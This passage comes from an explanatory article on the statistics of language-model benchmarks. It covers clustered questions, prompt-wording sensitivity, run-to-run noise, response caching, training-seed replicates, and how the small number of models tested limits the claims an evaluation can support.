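Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column shows how many independent questions would give the same precision, calculated as the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

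| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides about a third as much independent evidence.

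Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, held the number of questions constant and varied only the number of templates they came from. A small mathematics model answered variants of GSM-Symbolic's template problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew samples of 100 questions from them. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points with 100 templates and one variant of each, and 9.2 points with 10 templates and ten variants of each. The model's results on two variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so doubling the variants per template from 5 to 10 would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

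Even a weak correlation between questions in the same group matters when the groups are large. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, draws on 12 code repositories, and for a typical system the repository explains only 3.4% of the variance in results. Yet when Qiu took 40 tasks from two repositories instead of sampling them at random, the standard deviation of the score rose from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

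Analysts have to decide what counts as a group. GSM-Symbolic has 250 templates derived from 100 original problems, and Qiu had to redo an analysis that had separated the templates but not the problems behind them. Topics do not always count as groups. Scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, vary by subject and difficulty, but this variation adds no uncertainty if every version of the test would contain the same mix of both.

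The published corrections are smaller for comparisons between models. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) compared 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Pall combined the 34 source documents into 27 groups because some questions involved two documents. Of the 66 pairs of models, 36 differed significantly when the bootstrap resampled questions and 29 when it resampled groups. Nine pairs changed status, so eight must have lost significance and one gained it. None of the nine was a comparison that Pall had singled out as a finding.

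In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had four models write research proposals in response to 200 sets of related papers. Each set gave six pairwise comparisons between models, or 1,200 in total. A judge model assessed every comparison twice, with the proposals in opposite orders, and the researchers merged the two verdicts because counting them separately would have doubled the apparent sample size. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but all 10,000 resamples produced the same ranking.

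A difficult document lowers both models' scores, so some of its effect cancels when the models are compared. That probably explains part of the difference from Miller's threefold inflation, which was for single scores. The remaining correction can still change a conclusion if the result was close to the threshold.

### Groups without labels

Questions can be related without sharing a label such as a passage or template number. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results of 8 to 14 models on each of four benchmarks and reports that many questions had similar patterns of success and failure across models. Similarity between the texts of the questions explained this on only one benchmark, a summarisation task. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, models failed the similar questions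 for the same reason, such as poor arithmetic.

This is weaker evidence of dependence than it appears. Siska and colleagues compared the real results with versions that shuffled each model's results across questions. Shuffling also removes ordinary differences in difficulty, so a benchmark of independent questions, some easy and some hard, would fail the same test. Siska and colleagues also gave the questions random weights 100,000 times, which imitates drawing new sets of questions, and saw accuracy shift by up to 10% on three benchmarks. But even without any hidden groups, with 1,200 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the most extreme of 100,000 fresh draws would be about 6 points above or below the average.

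Their other reweighting, which weighted questions by the groups they had found, is more informative. It moved some models by as many as five places in the ranking. The order of the models therefore depends on the mix of questions, and error bars can't show which mix is right for a given use.

In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped questions by the similarity of their text and estimated the number of groups from the data. On four sets of adversarial inputs, designed to make a model misbehave, they estimated that the usual approach overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. They tested only two small models, each with 2.8 billion parameters, and assumed that every question in a group has the same chance of success.

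Their intervals are nevertheless mostly narrower than the usual ones. On one set, the usual interval for a success rate is 22% to 40%, while one version of their model gives 24% to 28%. The model averages success rates over the groups in the benchmark and does not account for how the groups might differ in another benchmark. Its intervals therefore apply only to the existing groups, and claims about new kinds of question need wider ones.

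### Small benchmarks

The multiplier of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

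The failure is most obvious when a model answers every question correctly. For a score of 20 out of 20, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, gives 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, which gives almost the same answer here. In their small simulations, paired intervals based on the normal curve and Miller's clustered standard errors also failed, but a Bayesian model that included the groups did not.

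When questions are clustered, there must be many groups, and adding questions to the same groups does not help. When Qiu resampled whole templates from a sample with only 10 of them, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With 40 programming tasks from two repositories, they contained it 53% of the time. With a single repository they never did, because one group contains no information about how groups differ. Qiu corrected for this by estimating the correlation from other questions or from earlier systems' results, then multiplying the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98% when the score was the average success rate of single attempts. It did not work for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%.

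### A thousand questions in one wording

An evaluation that asks a thousand questions in one prompt wording samples many questions but only one wording. If that wording suits a model unusually well, it can raise the model's average score across all the questions, and adding more questions will not remove the effect.

In the running example, the gain from the instruction has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions and 2 across wordings. Suppose the researchers had used only one wording. With the 4 models fixed and run noise left out, the variance of the mean gain would be 400/n for a claim about that wording and 400/n + 4 for a claim about similar wordings.

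| Questions | 95% margin, this wording only | 95% margin, similar wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±2.8 points | ±4.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.2 points | ±4.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.4 points | ±3.9 points |

The interval in the middle column narrows around the gain for this one wording, which may differ by several points from the average gain over all wordings. Ball and colleagues found such a gap in GPT-4's scores when they moved the list in their counting task. The right-hand column is available only because the example is invented. Researchers cannot measure the spread between wordings by testing just one.

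### How many wordings are enough

In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) treat all the wordings that preserve a task's meaning as a population, and the tested wordings as a sample from it. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, they varied the phrasing of the instructions, the order and labels of the answer options, and the characters separating the options. The models' score distributions often overlapped, so a tester could have picked a wording to favour a particular model. On the third benchmark, SimpleQA, they also drew new questions each time, so the spread in scores there comes partly from the questions.

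Lior and colleagues call an evaluation reliable if there is less than a 10% chance that the average over the tested wordings is more than 1 point from the average over all wordings, with a similar condition for the variance. The number of wordings needed depends on the model and the benchmark. By the normal approximation, the condition on the average requires about 11 wordings if scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across wordings, and 44 if it is 4 points. Lior and colleagues estimate the number from 100 random wordings on a reference model. They found that the estimate from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was a safe upper limit on the number needed for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. They also discuss PromptEval, a 2024 method for evaluating models over many prompts, which is harder to apply to free text because it assumes that answers are either right or wrong.

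These calculations assume that the wordings are independent draws, but 12 paraphrases of an instruction written by one model may all share its style. If their effects had a correlation of 0.5, the 12 paraphrases would provide less information than two independent wordings. This follows from the same design effect that applies to questions about a passage.

### How much wording matters

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of eight benchmarks and tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded. Some alterations introduced errors such as typos and split words. Others added padding such as quotation marks and blank lines, added context such as a persona, or paraphrased the question. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, under the worst alteration of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

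| Model | Word errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing made little difference to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because a language model wrote the paraphrases, which could have made the questions more uniform and easier for other models to read. The effects may also have averaged out across the test, because each question had its own paraphrase and a helpful rewording of one could offset an unhelpful rewording of another. A change to the instructions applies to every question at once, so its effect does not average out in the same way.

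A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change of order, including swaps between nearly tied models that could have happened on a rerun. The researchers ran each test only once.

They also report that alterations account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. They base this figure on how often the same question switches between right and wrong, and they describe it as an upper limit because some switches come from run noise. The figure does not show how far the average score moves. If a new wording makes 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, 40 results change but the average stays the same. The drops in the table can't serve as standard deviations either, because each is for the worst alteration of its type. To calculate an error bar for new wordings, researchers need the average score for each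 wording and the spread of those averages.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested paraphrased benchmark questions and concluded that benchmarks compare models reasonably well but overstate their absolute performance. This would be expected if rewording lowers most models' scores by similar amounts, since a shared drop doesn't change the differences between models. The rankings in *Brittlebench* changed because some alterations affected certain models much more than others.

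### Wording and the scoring rule

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how testers score answers. Many testers use a program that looks for the answer in a fixed format, such as a single letter. If a new wording leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", the program may mark a correct answer wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared such programs with a language model that judges whether the answer is correct. The judge produced higher scores that varied much less between wordings, and the paper concludes that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Programs with carefully designed rules were about as stable as the judge.

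On newer benchmarks scored by a judge, model rankings under 12 wordings had a rank correlation of 0.81, which the paper describes as high. In *Brittlebench*, the correlation between rankings before and after an alteration, with no solved examples in the prompt, ranged from about 0.63 to 0.91, so the two papers' results are closer than their conclusions suggest.

Pall's study of financial regulation shows how much the scoring rule can matter when the wording and the answers stay the same. Under strict text matching, the 12 models scored between 75.1% and 89.7%. A judge model scored the same answers between 87.2% and 94.8%, and its ranking had no detectable correlation with the strict one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill ranked last under strict matching, but the judge accepted 94% of that model's rejected answers on the three tasks it reviewed. However, in 174 cases where the judge disagreed with a second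 judge model, Pall sided with the first judge only 43% of the time.

A lenient judge also pushes scores towards 100%, where they have less room to vary, which may explain some of the stability that *Flaw or Artifact?* found. Researchers who want to know whether a model can solve a problem should remove scoring errors before estimating the variation between wordings. But if a company's software will reject answers in the wrong format, the company needs to count those failures, so strict scoring is appropriate.

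### Wordings that pose the same task

Averaging over wordings makes sense only if they all pose the same task. Romanou and colleagues count an alteration as equivalent if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes no information needed to find it. A language model checked 100 examples of each alteration on each benchmark, and three experts checked smaller samples of the riskiest types, such as deleted or merged words. In 99.8% of cases, all the crucial information remained.

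That check is necessary, but it does not guarantee that wordings are equivalent. A wording that tells the model to reason step by step leaves the correct answer unchanged but asks for a different kind of response. Solved examples can also change what a test measures, as Li and Ni's reversals showed, yet *ReliableEval* includes different choices of solved examples for SimpleQA among its meaning-preserving wordings. In the running example, a wording that already says "review your work carefully" would contain part of the instruction under test, so the gain from adding the instruction would look smaller even though the instruction was no less useful.

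A practical test is to ask whether the researchers would be willing to run the study with any one of the wordings alone and still make the same claim.

A set of equivalent wordings can still misrepresent the wordings that a claim is about. Lior and colleagues treat all meaning-preserving wordings as equally likely, which is convenient, but people use some more often than others. To support a claim about questions typed by the public, the sample should include typos, and perhaps give common errors more weight. Typos are unnecessary if the claim is about a company's carefully edited templates, and including them would add variation that the company's users will never see.

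### Claims that more questions and wordings can support

With enough questions and wordings, researchers can measure a gain very precisely for the models they tested. If the researchers in the running example used 10,000 questions and 50 wordings, the standard error for their 4 models on new questions in new wordings would fall from 1.88 to 0.35 points. A 4-point gain would then be beyond reasonable doubt for those models.

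The standard error for a claim about language models in general would fall only from 2.75 to 2.03 points, because the study would still contain 4 models. Even with unlimited questions and wordings, it would not fall below 2.00. At that limit the gain would be 2.0 standard errors, below the t threshold of about 3.2 for a sample of 4.

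## Seeds as the unit: repeated answers and retrained models

In a paper, results "over three seeds" can mean that one model answered the same questions three times with different sampling seeds, or that three models were trained separately with different training seeds, and these support very different claims.

*Projected Distillation* (2026), which introduces a method for training models on hard problems, reports results for both retrained models and repeated answers. Three models trained on mathematics using the method, each with a different training seed, scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on the MATH-500 problems. When the researchers instead repeated the answers of a single model, its scores on large benchmarks typically varied by about 0.6 points. A score that barely changes when a model is rerun may therefore change much more when the model is retrained. The three trained models average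 58.3%, with a standard error of 13.7 points. With only three values, the 95% interval extends below 0% and above 100%.

### What averaging over runs removes

The distance between one answer's score and the model's overall average has two parts. One is the distance from the overall average to the question's own average, and the other is the distance from the question's average to this particular answer. The second part averages zero within every question, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add. This is the law of total variance:

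total variance = data variance + prediction variance

The formula for generalized accuracy uses this split. The variance of a benchmark score is the data variance divided by the number of questions, plus the prediction variance divided by the total number of answers.

Model A in the running example scores 71%, so for a single right-or-wrong answer, the data variance and prediction variance add up to 71 × 29 = 2,059 squared points. The averages of 15 answers per question have a standard deviation of 30 points. Their variance is therefore 900, which includes all of the data variance but only a fifteenth of the prediction variance. Solving the two equations gives a data variance of about 817 and a prediction variance of about 1,242. On 200 questions, the standard error is 3.21 points with one run, 2.12 with 15 and 2.02 with an unlimited number, so after 15 runs only new questions can improve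 the estimate much.

Repeated answers can also help find faulty questions in a benchmark. Zhang, Cai and Chen, in *Beyond the Singular*, look for such questions using the share of correct answers to each question as a measure of its difficulty.

### Pairing and averaging together

In a comparison of two models, pairing reduces the data variance and averaging over runs reduces the prediction variance. The table gives the standard error, in points, of the gap between models A and B.

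| Design, 200 questions per model | 1 run | 15 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each model | 4.54 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| Same questions, paired | 3.81 | 1.68 | 1.41 |

Pairing lowers the standard error by 44% with 15 runs but by only 16% with one run, because most of the noise then comes from the runs.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* tests how common this pattern is by comparing every pair of models with similar scores on a range of benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 if the comparison is unpaired and each model answers each problem once. Either pairing the comparison or averaging over repeated answers lowers the threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers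 it to between 2 and 4.

Averaging helps most when the models being compared are similar. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the data standard error was about a sixth of the prediction standard error. Averaging each model's results over five successive stages of training raised the difference between them from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

The balance also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was prediction noise at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. All these results come from tests that score answers for correctness, and the analysis treats questions as independent. Related questions would add data noise that more runs would not remove.

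Averaging over runs measures the accuracy of a typical single answer, but users may not rely on single answers. Suppose one model answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another 90% of the time. A user who takes the most common of many answers will get nearly every question right with either model. Enough runs can also make a difference of 0.1 points statistically significant, so researchers still have to decide how large a difference matters.

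### What repeated scores leave out

Error bars computed only from reruns, like those on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, include prediction noise but not data noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives an extreme example in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each repeats its own answers exactly on every run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The spread between runs is zero, but on a fresh set of 100 questions each model's total would typically differ from its average by about 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that one model is better.

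*HintMR* (2026) shows how large the omission can be on a small benchmark. It tested whether hints from another model help a small model solve AIME competition problems, and ran each condition eight times. The standard errors were at most 1.6 points, which the paper describes as "stable performance across runs". With the best hints, the model scored 46.6% on AIME-2024, with a standard error of 1.6. This error leaves out variation between problems, which the law of total variance can roughly estimate. A single answer has a total variance of about 2,490 squared points, of which about 600 comes from the spread between runs. The remaining 1,900 or so comes from differences between about 30 problems. For a claim about similar problems, the standard error is therefore about 8 points.

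The best hints improved the score by 28 points, which is probably too much to be explained by the choice of problems. The smallest gain on AIME-2024, 5.2 points, is more than 4 standard errors if only run noise counts, but it equals only about one and a half problems. On AIME-2025, two conditions scored 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, but a Wilson interval for 0 out of 30 problems runs from 0% to 11%.

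Even researchers who only want to know the run noise should calculate the variance between answers to each question and average it over questions, rather than use the variance of a handful of benchmark scores. Five runs give only five scores, which makes the variance estimate very imprecise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports a simulation with 100 questions and 5 runs in which the estimate from benchmark scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

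### Run noise on small benchmarks

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems. Two of the benchmarks are small. AIME'24 has 30 questions and AMC'23 has 40, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points on the first and 2.5 on the second. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. If the answers to 30 questions are independent, sampling randomness can produce a standard deviation of at most √(50 × 50/30) = 9.1 points, so it can hardly explain the largest figures alone. Those figures may be ranges between the lowest and highest scores.

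The lower end agrees with *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), in which one model answered each AIME'24 question 128 times. The paper divided the answers into 16 sets of 8, and the average score of a set had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. A single run would then have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The share of questions the model solved at least once in 8 attempts had a higher standard deviation than the average score, 5.5 points, because each question contributes a single pass or fail however many attempts the model makes.

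Agents, which work through a task in many steps, also vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two sets of supporting software. Scores varied between runs by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. They warn that published improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

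According to calculations in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. Those numbers match a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, 80% power and no allowance for the choice of tasks, so they are enough for a claim about the same 500 tasks but not about similar ones. The paper also reports 52 runs per pairing of coding agent and model on a single task. This measures run noise on that task well, but it cannot show whether other tasks behave the same way.

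Some agents' results hardly vary from run to run. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a computer-use agent attempted 50 tasks five times each. It got full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in none on 6, and in some on the other 2. More than 90% of the variance in these passes and failures lies between tasks, so more runs of the same tasks would add almost no information, and the money would be better spent on new tasks.

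### Runs counted as participants

Researchers who adapt psychology experiments for language models often give one model the same experiment many times and call each run a participant. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how winning or losing various sums would feel. In the main study, they ran each of nine models 30 times per condition and called the runs "LLM-participants". They explain that their intervals cover the choice and order of the stimuli and the randomness of sampling for one configuration of one model, but not a population of humans, models or model versions.

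The distinction matters in their results because two models differ by about 25 points, while each model's interval is little more than a point wide. For Gemini 3 Flash, the fitted rating of a £1 gain was 24.3 points more intense than that of a £1 loss (interval 23.6 to 24.9). For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 1.3 points less intense (interval −1.9 to −0.7).

The word "seed" has a third meaning in this study. Each LLM-participant has a seed that fixes its stimuli and their order, while the model's own sampling has no fixed seed. In one condition, every outcome had a separate prompt, so the ratings of one LLM-participant had little in common beyond the stimulus set and its order. In another, the model could see its earlier ratings, and its runs diverged. Some runs gave ratings proportional to the sums, and others rated nearly all gains alike. Here the run is a natural unit for a claim about that model,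 because each rating may depend on the ones before it. Counting the individual ratings as independent would be pseudoreplication, even for a claim limited to that model.

Lin makes the same distinction. The independent unit is the session when researchers test how consistently one model responds, and the model when they compare models. In a comparison, the sample size is the number of models, even if researchers average 20 runs of each. Lin also warns against planning a study by putting the spread of a model's answers into ordinary power formulas. Models usually vary less than people do, which makes a very small sample look sufficient.

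In the running example, the researchers could treat each model's 5 runs as separate participants, which gives 20 participants across the 4 models. Averaging each participant's gain over 200 questions and 3 wordings removes most of the run noise, so the participants differ mainly because the models do. With questions and wordings fixed, a test on the 20 gains would typically give a standard error of about 0.92 points, which puts the 4-point gain at 4.4 standard errors. The correct standard error for a claim about models like these is 2.05 points. If the researchers increased the runs to 100 per model, the test's standard error would fall to about 0.20 points, which would put the gain at 20 standard errors. The correct standard error would fall only to 2.00 points, because there would still be 4 models.

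### Identical answers from a cache

Repeating a request does not always produce a new measurement. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) requested each grade three times to measure how consistently models grade other models' answers. The requests went through a gateway, a service that passes them on to different providers. The gateway stored the first response and sent it again whenever it received an identical request. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies, and the run noise appeared to be zero. Anand had logged the identifier of every response and discovered the problem because the copies had the same identifiers as the originals.

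Lin distinguishes this from prompt caching, which is harmless because the provider stores only its processing of the input and still generates a new answer. According to Lin, major providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic did not reuse whole answers at the time of writing, but gateways and researchers' own software may. Researchers can switch off this reuse or add a unique identifier to each prompt. Switching it off is preferable where possible, because the identifier slightly changes the input.

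If a cache returned the same answers in all 5 runs of the running example, the 12,000 pairs would contain only 2,400 distinct ones, and the run term would be 2500/2400 = 1.04 instead of 0.21. For a claim about models in general, the standard error would rise only from 2.75 to 2.89 points. For a claim about these 4 models on these questions in these wordings, it would rise from 0.46 to 1.02 points, but the researchers would report a standard error of zero because they would see no variation between runs.

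Repeated answers can legitimately be identical at temperature 0. But Bjarnason and colleagues still found variation at that setting, so the response identifiers are worth checking if a long task shows a spread of exactly zero.

### Retrained models as replicates

When a claim is about a training method, the unit is the trained model. A training seed can make a model better or worse on many questions at once, so neither more questions nor more runs can average out its effect. If researchers train S models with each method, training chance alone gives the difference between the methods a standard error of

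√(2 × variance between training seeds / S)

Suppose that the scores of models trained with the same method have a standard deviation of 2 points. With one model per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 2.83 points, and the researchers cannot estimate it from their own results. With three models per method, the standard error is 1.63 points, and after the t correction the methods must differ by about 4.5 points for the difference to be significant. With five per method, that threshold is about 2.9 points.

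*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* directly checks what happens when researchers use questions as the unit instead. It compares pairs of models that differ only in training seed. Since the method is the same, a test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in about 5% of pairs. More pairs than that differed significantly on the NQ benchmark, and fewer did on HellaSwag. The paper concludes that the spread between training seeds is no substitute for an ordinary significance test. That is correct for a claim about two particular models, but for a claim about methods, the excess on NQ consists of false alarms, as in Hurlbert's beetle example.

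The spread between training seeds varies widely, and *Projected Distillation* is an extreme case. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tested whether AI agents can improve a model with 4 billion parameters. Across three training seeds, most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9. In *PRISM* (2026), which trains a model to organise teams of agents, most were below 0.6 points and the largest was 1.94. A standard deviation estimated from three values is very uncertain, since the true value could plausibly be from half to six times the estimate. *PRISM* gives stronger evidence of a small spread than a single estimate would, because the spread was small for several methods and benchmarks.

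The *PRISM* models also all started from the same trained model and differed only in the last stage of training. They are replicates for a claim about that stage applied to that starting model, but they don't show how much results vary by chance in the earlier training. *StudentSim* (2026), which trains models to imitate students, repeated both stages of its own method for each seed. It reports no spread across seeds for the commercial models in its comparison because it did not train them. That is appropriate if the claim is that its method beats those particular models.

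### Fifty small models

Retraining a language model from scratch is expensive, so most evidence about its effects comes from small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 9 new copies of Pythia, a public family of models, at each of 5 sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making 50 models with the 5 originals. Each seed changed the starting weights and how the training documents were grouped into batches, while the source data and settings stayed the same.

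Average accuracy was consistent across seeds, but individual answers were less consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was about 0.5 by the end of training, so two models trained with the same recipe could have nearly the same score while giving different answers to many questions. A study of which questions a model gets right therefore needs retrained copies, even if average accuracy hardly changes between them.

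Two of the 50 models were outliers. Both had sudden spikes in their training error, and both were among the 10 models of the largest size. On these figures, a researcher who trained one model of that size would have a one in five chance of getting an outlier. But two cases are too few to show whether the risk grows with size.

### What stays the same after retraining

Interpretability researchers often study a single model to find which parts of it produce its behaviour. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper reporting that two attention heads in the fourth layer of a small model keep track of noun phrases. An attention head is a component that determines which earlier words a model draws on as it processes each new one. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so researchers shouldn't expect heads with the same numbers to do the same job after retraining.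 For the finding to apply to other models, they have to specify which part of it should carry over.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five properties of a model component that could carry over from one model to another: what it does, when it develops in training, where it sits in the model, how it connects to other components, and how its weights are arranged. He tested timing and position on attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. He measured this attention at 16 points in training, in Pythia models of four sizes with nine training seeds per size.

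The timing was much more consistent than the position. At every size, strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, though it developed somewhat earlier and more steeply in larger models. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others, and positions varied even more between sizes. The developmental curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. But any two curves that start low and rise at roughly the same time will be highly correlated, so the common starting point is better evidence of regular timing.

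Trott acknowledges that he chose a simple behaviour and closely related models, and that he measured where the heads attend, not whether the models' predictions depend on those heads. He also considers the objection that automated tools may soon analyse every new model directly, making generalisation unnecessary. He replies that researchers would still need a way to describe what the models have in common. The objection is stronger for someone who has to check one deployed model, because their claim is only about that model and needs no retrained copies.

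Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, show how a study can use retrained copies when repeating every analysis is impractical. They looked for attention heads that help a model distinguish the meanings of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Their main analyses use one released model of each size, but they repeated the analysis of development on all the seeds of the 14-million-parameter model. They also report that some heads in the 410-million-parameter model are more robust to changes in the sentence. Because the main analyses use only one model of each size, that difference could reflect chance in training as well as size.

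### An experiment with 72 training runs

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, treated training runs as replicates from the start. They asked whether a model that has learned a grammatical rule in one language applies it in another. In "Dogs on the donkey play", the verb agrees with "dogs", not with the nearer "donkey". Some models trained on first-language text that included sentences revealing this rule, and others trained on first-language text without them. All the models then trained on English text with such sentences removed.

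The design had 4 first languages, 2 versions of the training data and 3 degrees of vocabulary overlap, with 3 training seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 separately trained models. The analysis gives each training run and each test item its own random deviation, so one model that does well by chance is not counted as thousands of independent successes. Unlike in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, a single deviation per model is enough here, because each model received only one kind of training and its deviation already includes any difference in how it responds to that training.

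On the main test, with the full vocabulary shared, the revealing sentences raised accuracy by 5.5 points when the first language was English, 1.7 for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. The overall effect was clearly positive and was estimated from 36 models trained with the revealing sentences and 36 without, but each language's figure comes from only 3 models with them and 3 without. On a second, smaller test, the German figure was −2.5 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues list the low number of seeds and test items as one possible reason for the disagreement.

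### From small models to large ones

All the models in these three projects have at most 410 million parameters, apart from some larger Pythia models that Rivière and Trott tested. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. Results from the small models show that two training runs can give similar scores but different answers, and that an occasional run goes wrong, but they cannot show how often either happens in a large model or how many points its score would shift after retraining.

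The evidence that these findings apply to larger models is indirect. Van der Wal and colleagues found similar trends from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and Trott found that timing changed with size in a regular way. Both patterns could continue, but frontier models are far larger than the models they tested. Both studies also covered only initial training on text, while commercial models go through further stages. The results from *Projected Distillation* and *ParetoRSI-Gym* suggest that these later stages can add large differences. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of 10 retrained models with 7 billion parameters, but its intermediate versions are not public.

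Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model. Even if they could, retrained copies would not replace testing other models. Suppose that, in the running example, 4 of the 16 squared points of variance between models came from chance in training and 12 from differences in design and data. Ten retrained copies of each of the 4 models would reduce the model term from 4.00 to 12/4 + 4/40 = 3.10. The standard error for a claim about models in general would fall from 2.75 to 2.54 points, but this would require training 36 more models.

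## A small number of models as the unit

Retraining 36 extra copies barely narrowed the interval in the running example, because the study still had only 4 distinct models. Adding questions, wordings or runs eventually stops narrowing the interval too, and the width that remains depends only on how many models the researchers test and how much the effect varies between them.

### The floor under the standard error

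In the variance formula for the running example, adding wordings, questions and runs shrinks every term except the model term, which is 16/M for M models. If the instruction helps some models more on geometry and others more on algebra, this interaction adds a term, but that term is divided by the number of models times the number of questions, so it also approaches zero as the number of questions grows. The standard error therefore cannot fall below the between-model spread divided by √M, which is 4/√4 = 2 points for four models.

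Four models give 3 degrees of freedom, so the t multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96 and the 95% interval extends 6.4 points on either side of the average. With 10 models, the multiplier is 2.26 and the interval extends 2.9 points on either side. The table assumes unlimited questions, wordings and runs, and its last column gives the power to detect a true average gain of 4 points.

| Models | Standard error (points) | t multiplier | 95% margin (points) | Power |
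|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.18 | ±6.4 | 29% |
| 5 | 1.79 | 2.78 | ±5.0 | 40% |
| 6 | 1.63 | 2.57 | ±4.2 | 51% |
| 8 | 1.41 | 2.36 | ±3.3 | 68% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 2.26 | ±2.9 | 80% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 2.09 | ±1.9 | 99% |

The margins in the table apply when the estimated spread equals the true spread of 4 points. With 4 models, the estimate would fall between 1.1 and 7.1 points in 95% of studies, so the reported margin could be as small as 1.7 points or as large as 11.2.

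### Power with a few models

The t-test divides the average gain by its estimated standard error and compares the result with the t multiplier. For M models with a true gain of δ and a between-model spread of σ, that ratio is typically around δ√M/σ. Statisticians call δ√M/σ the noncentrality parameter and use the noncentral t distribution to convert it into power.

In the running example, the gain and the spread are both 4 points, so the parameter is √M. With 4 models it is 2.0, well below the test's threshold of 3.18. With 10 models it is 3.16, above a threshold that is now 2.26, and the power reaches 80%. The number of models required depends on the ratio of gain to spread. Reaching 80% power would take 5 models if the gain were twice the spread and 34 if it were half the spread.

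These numbers are minimums because they leave out every other source of error. With 10 models but the original 200 questions and 3 wordings, the power would be only about 40%.

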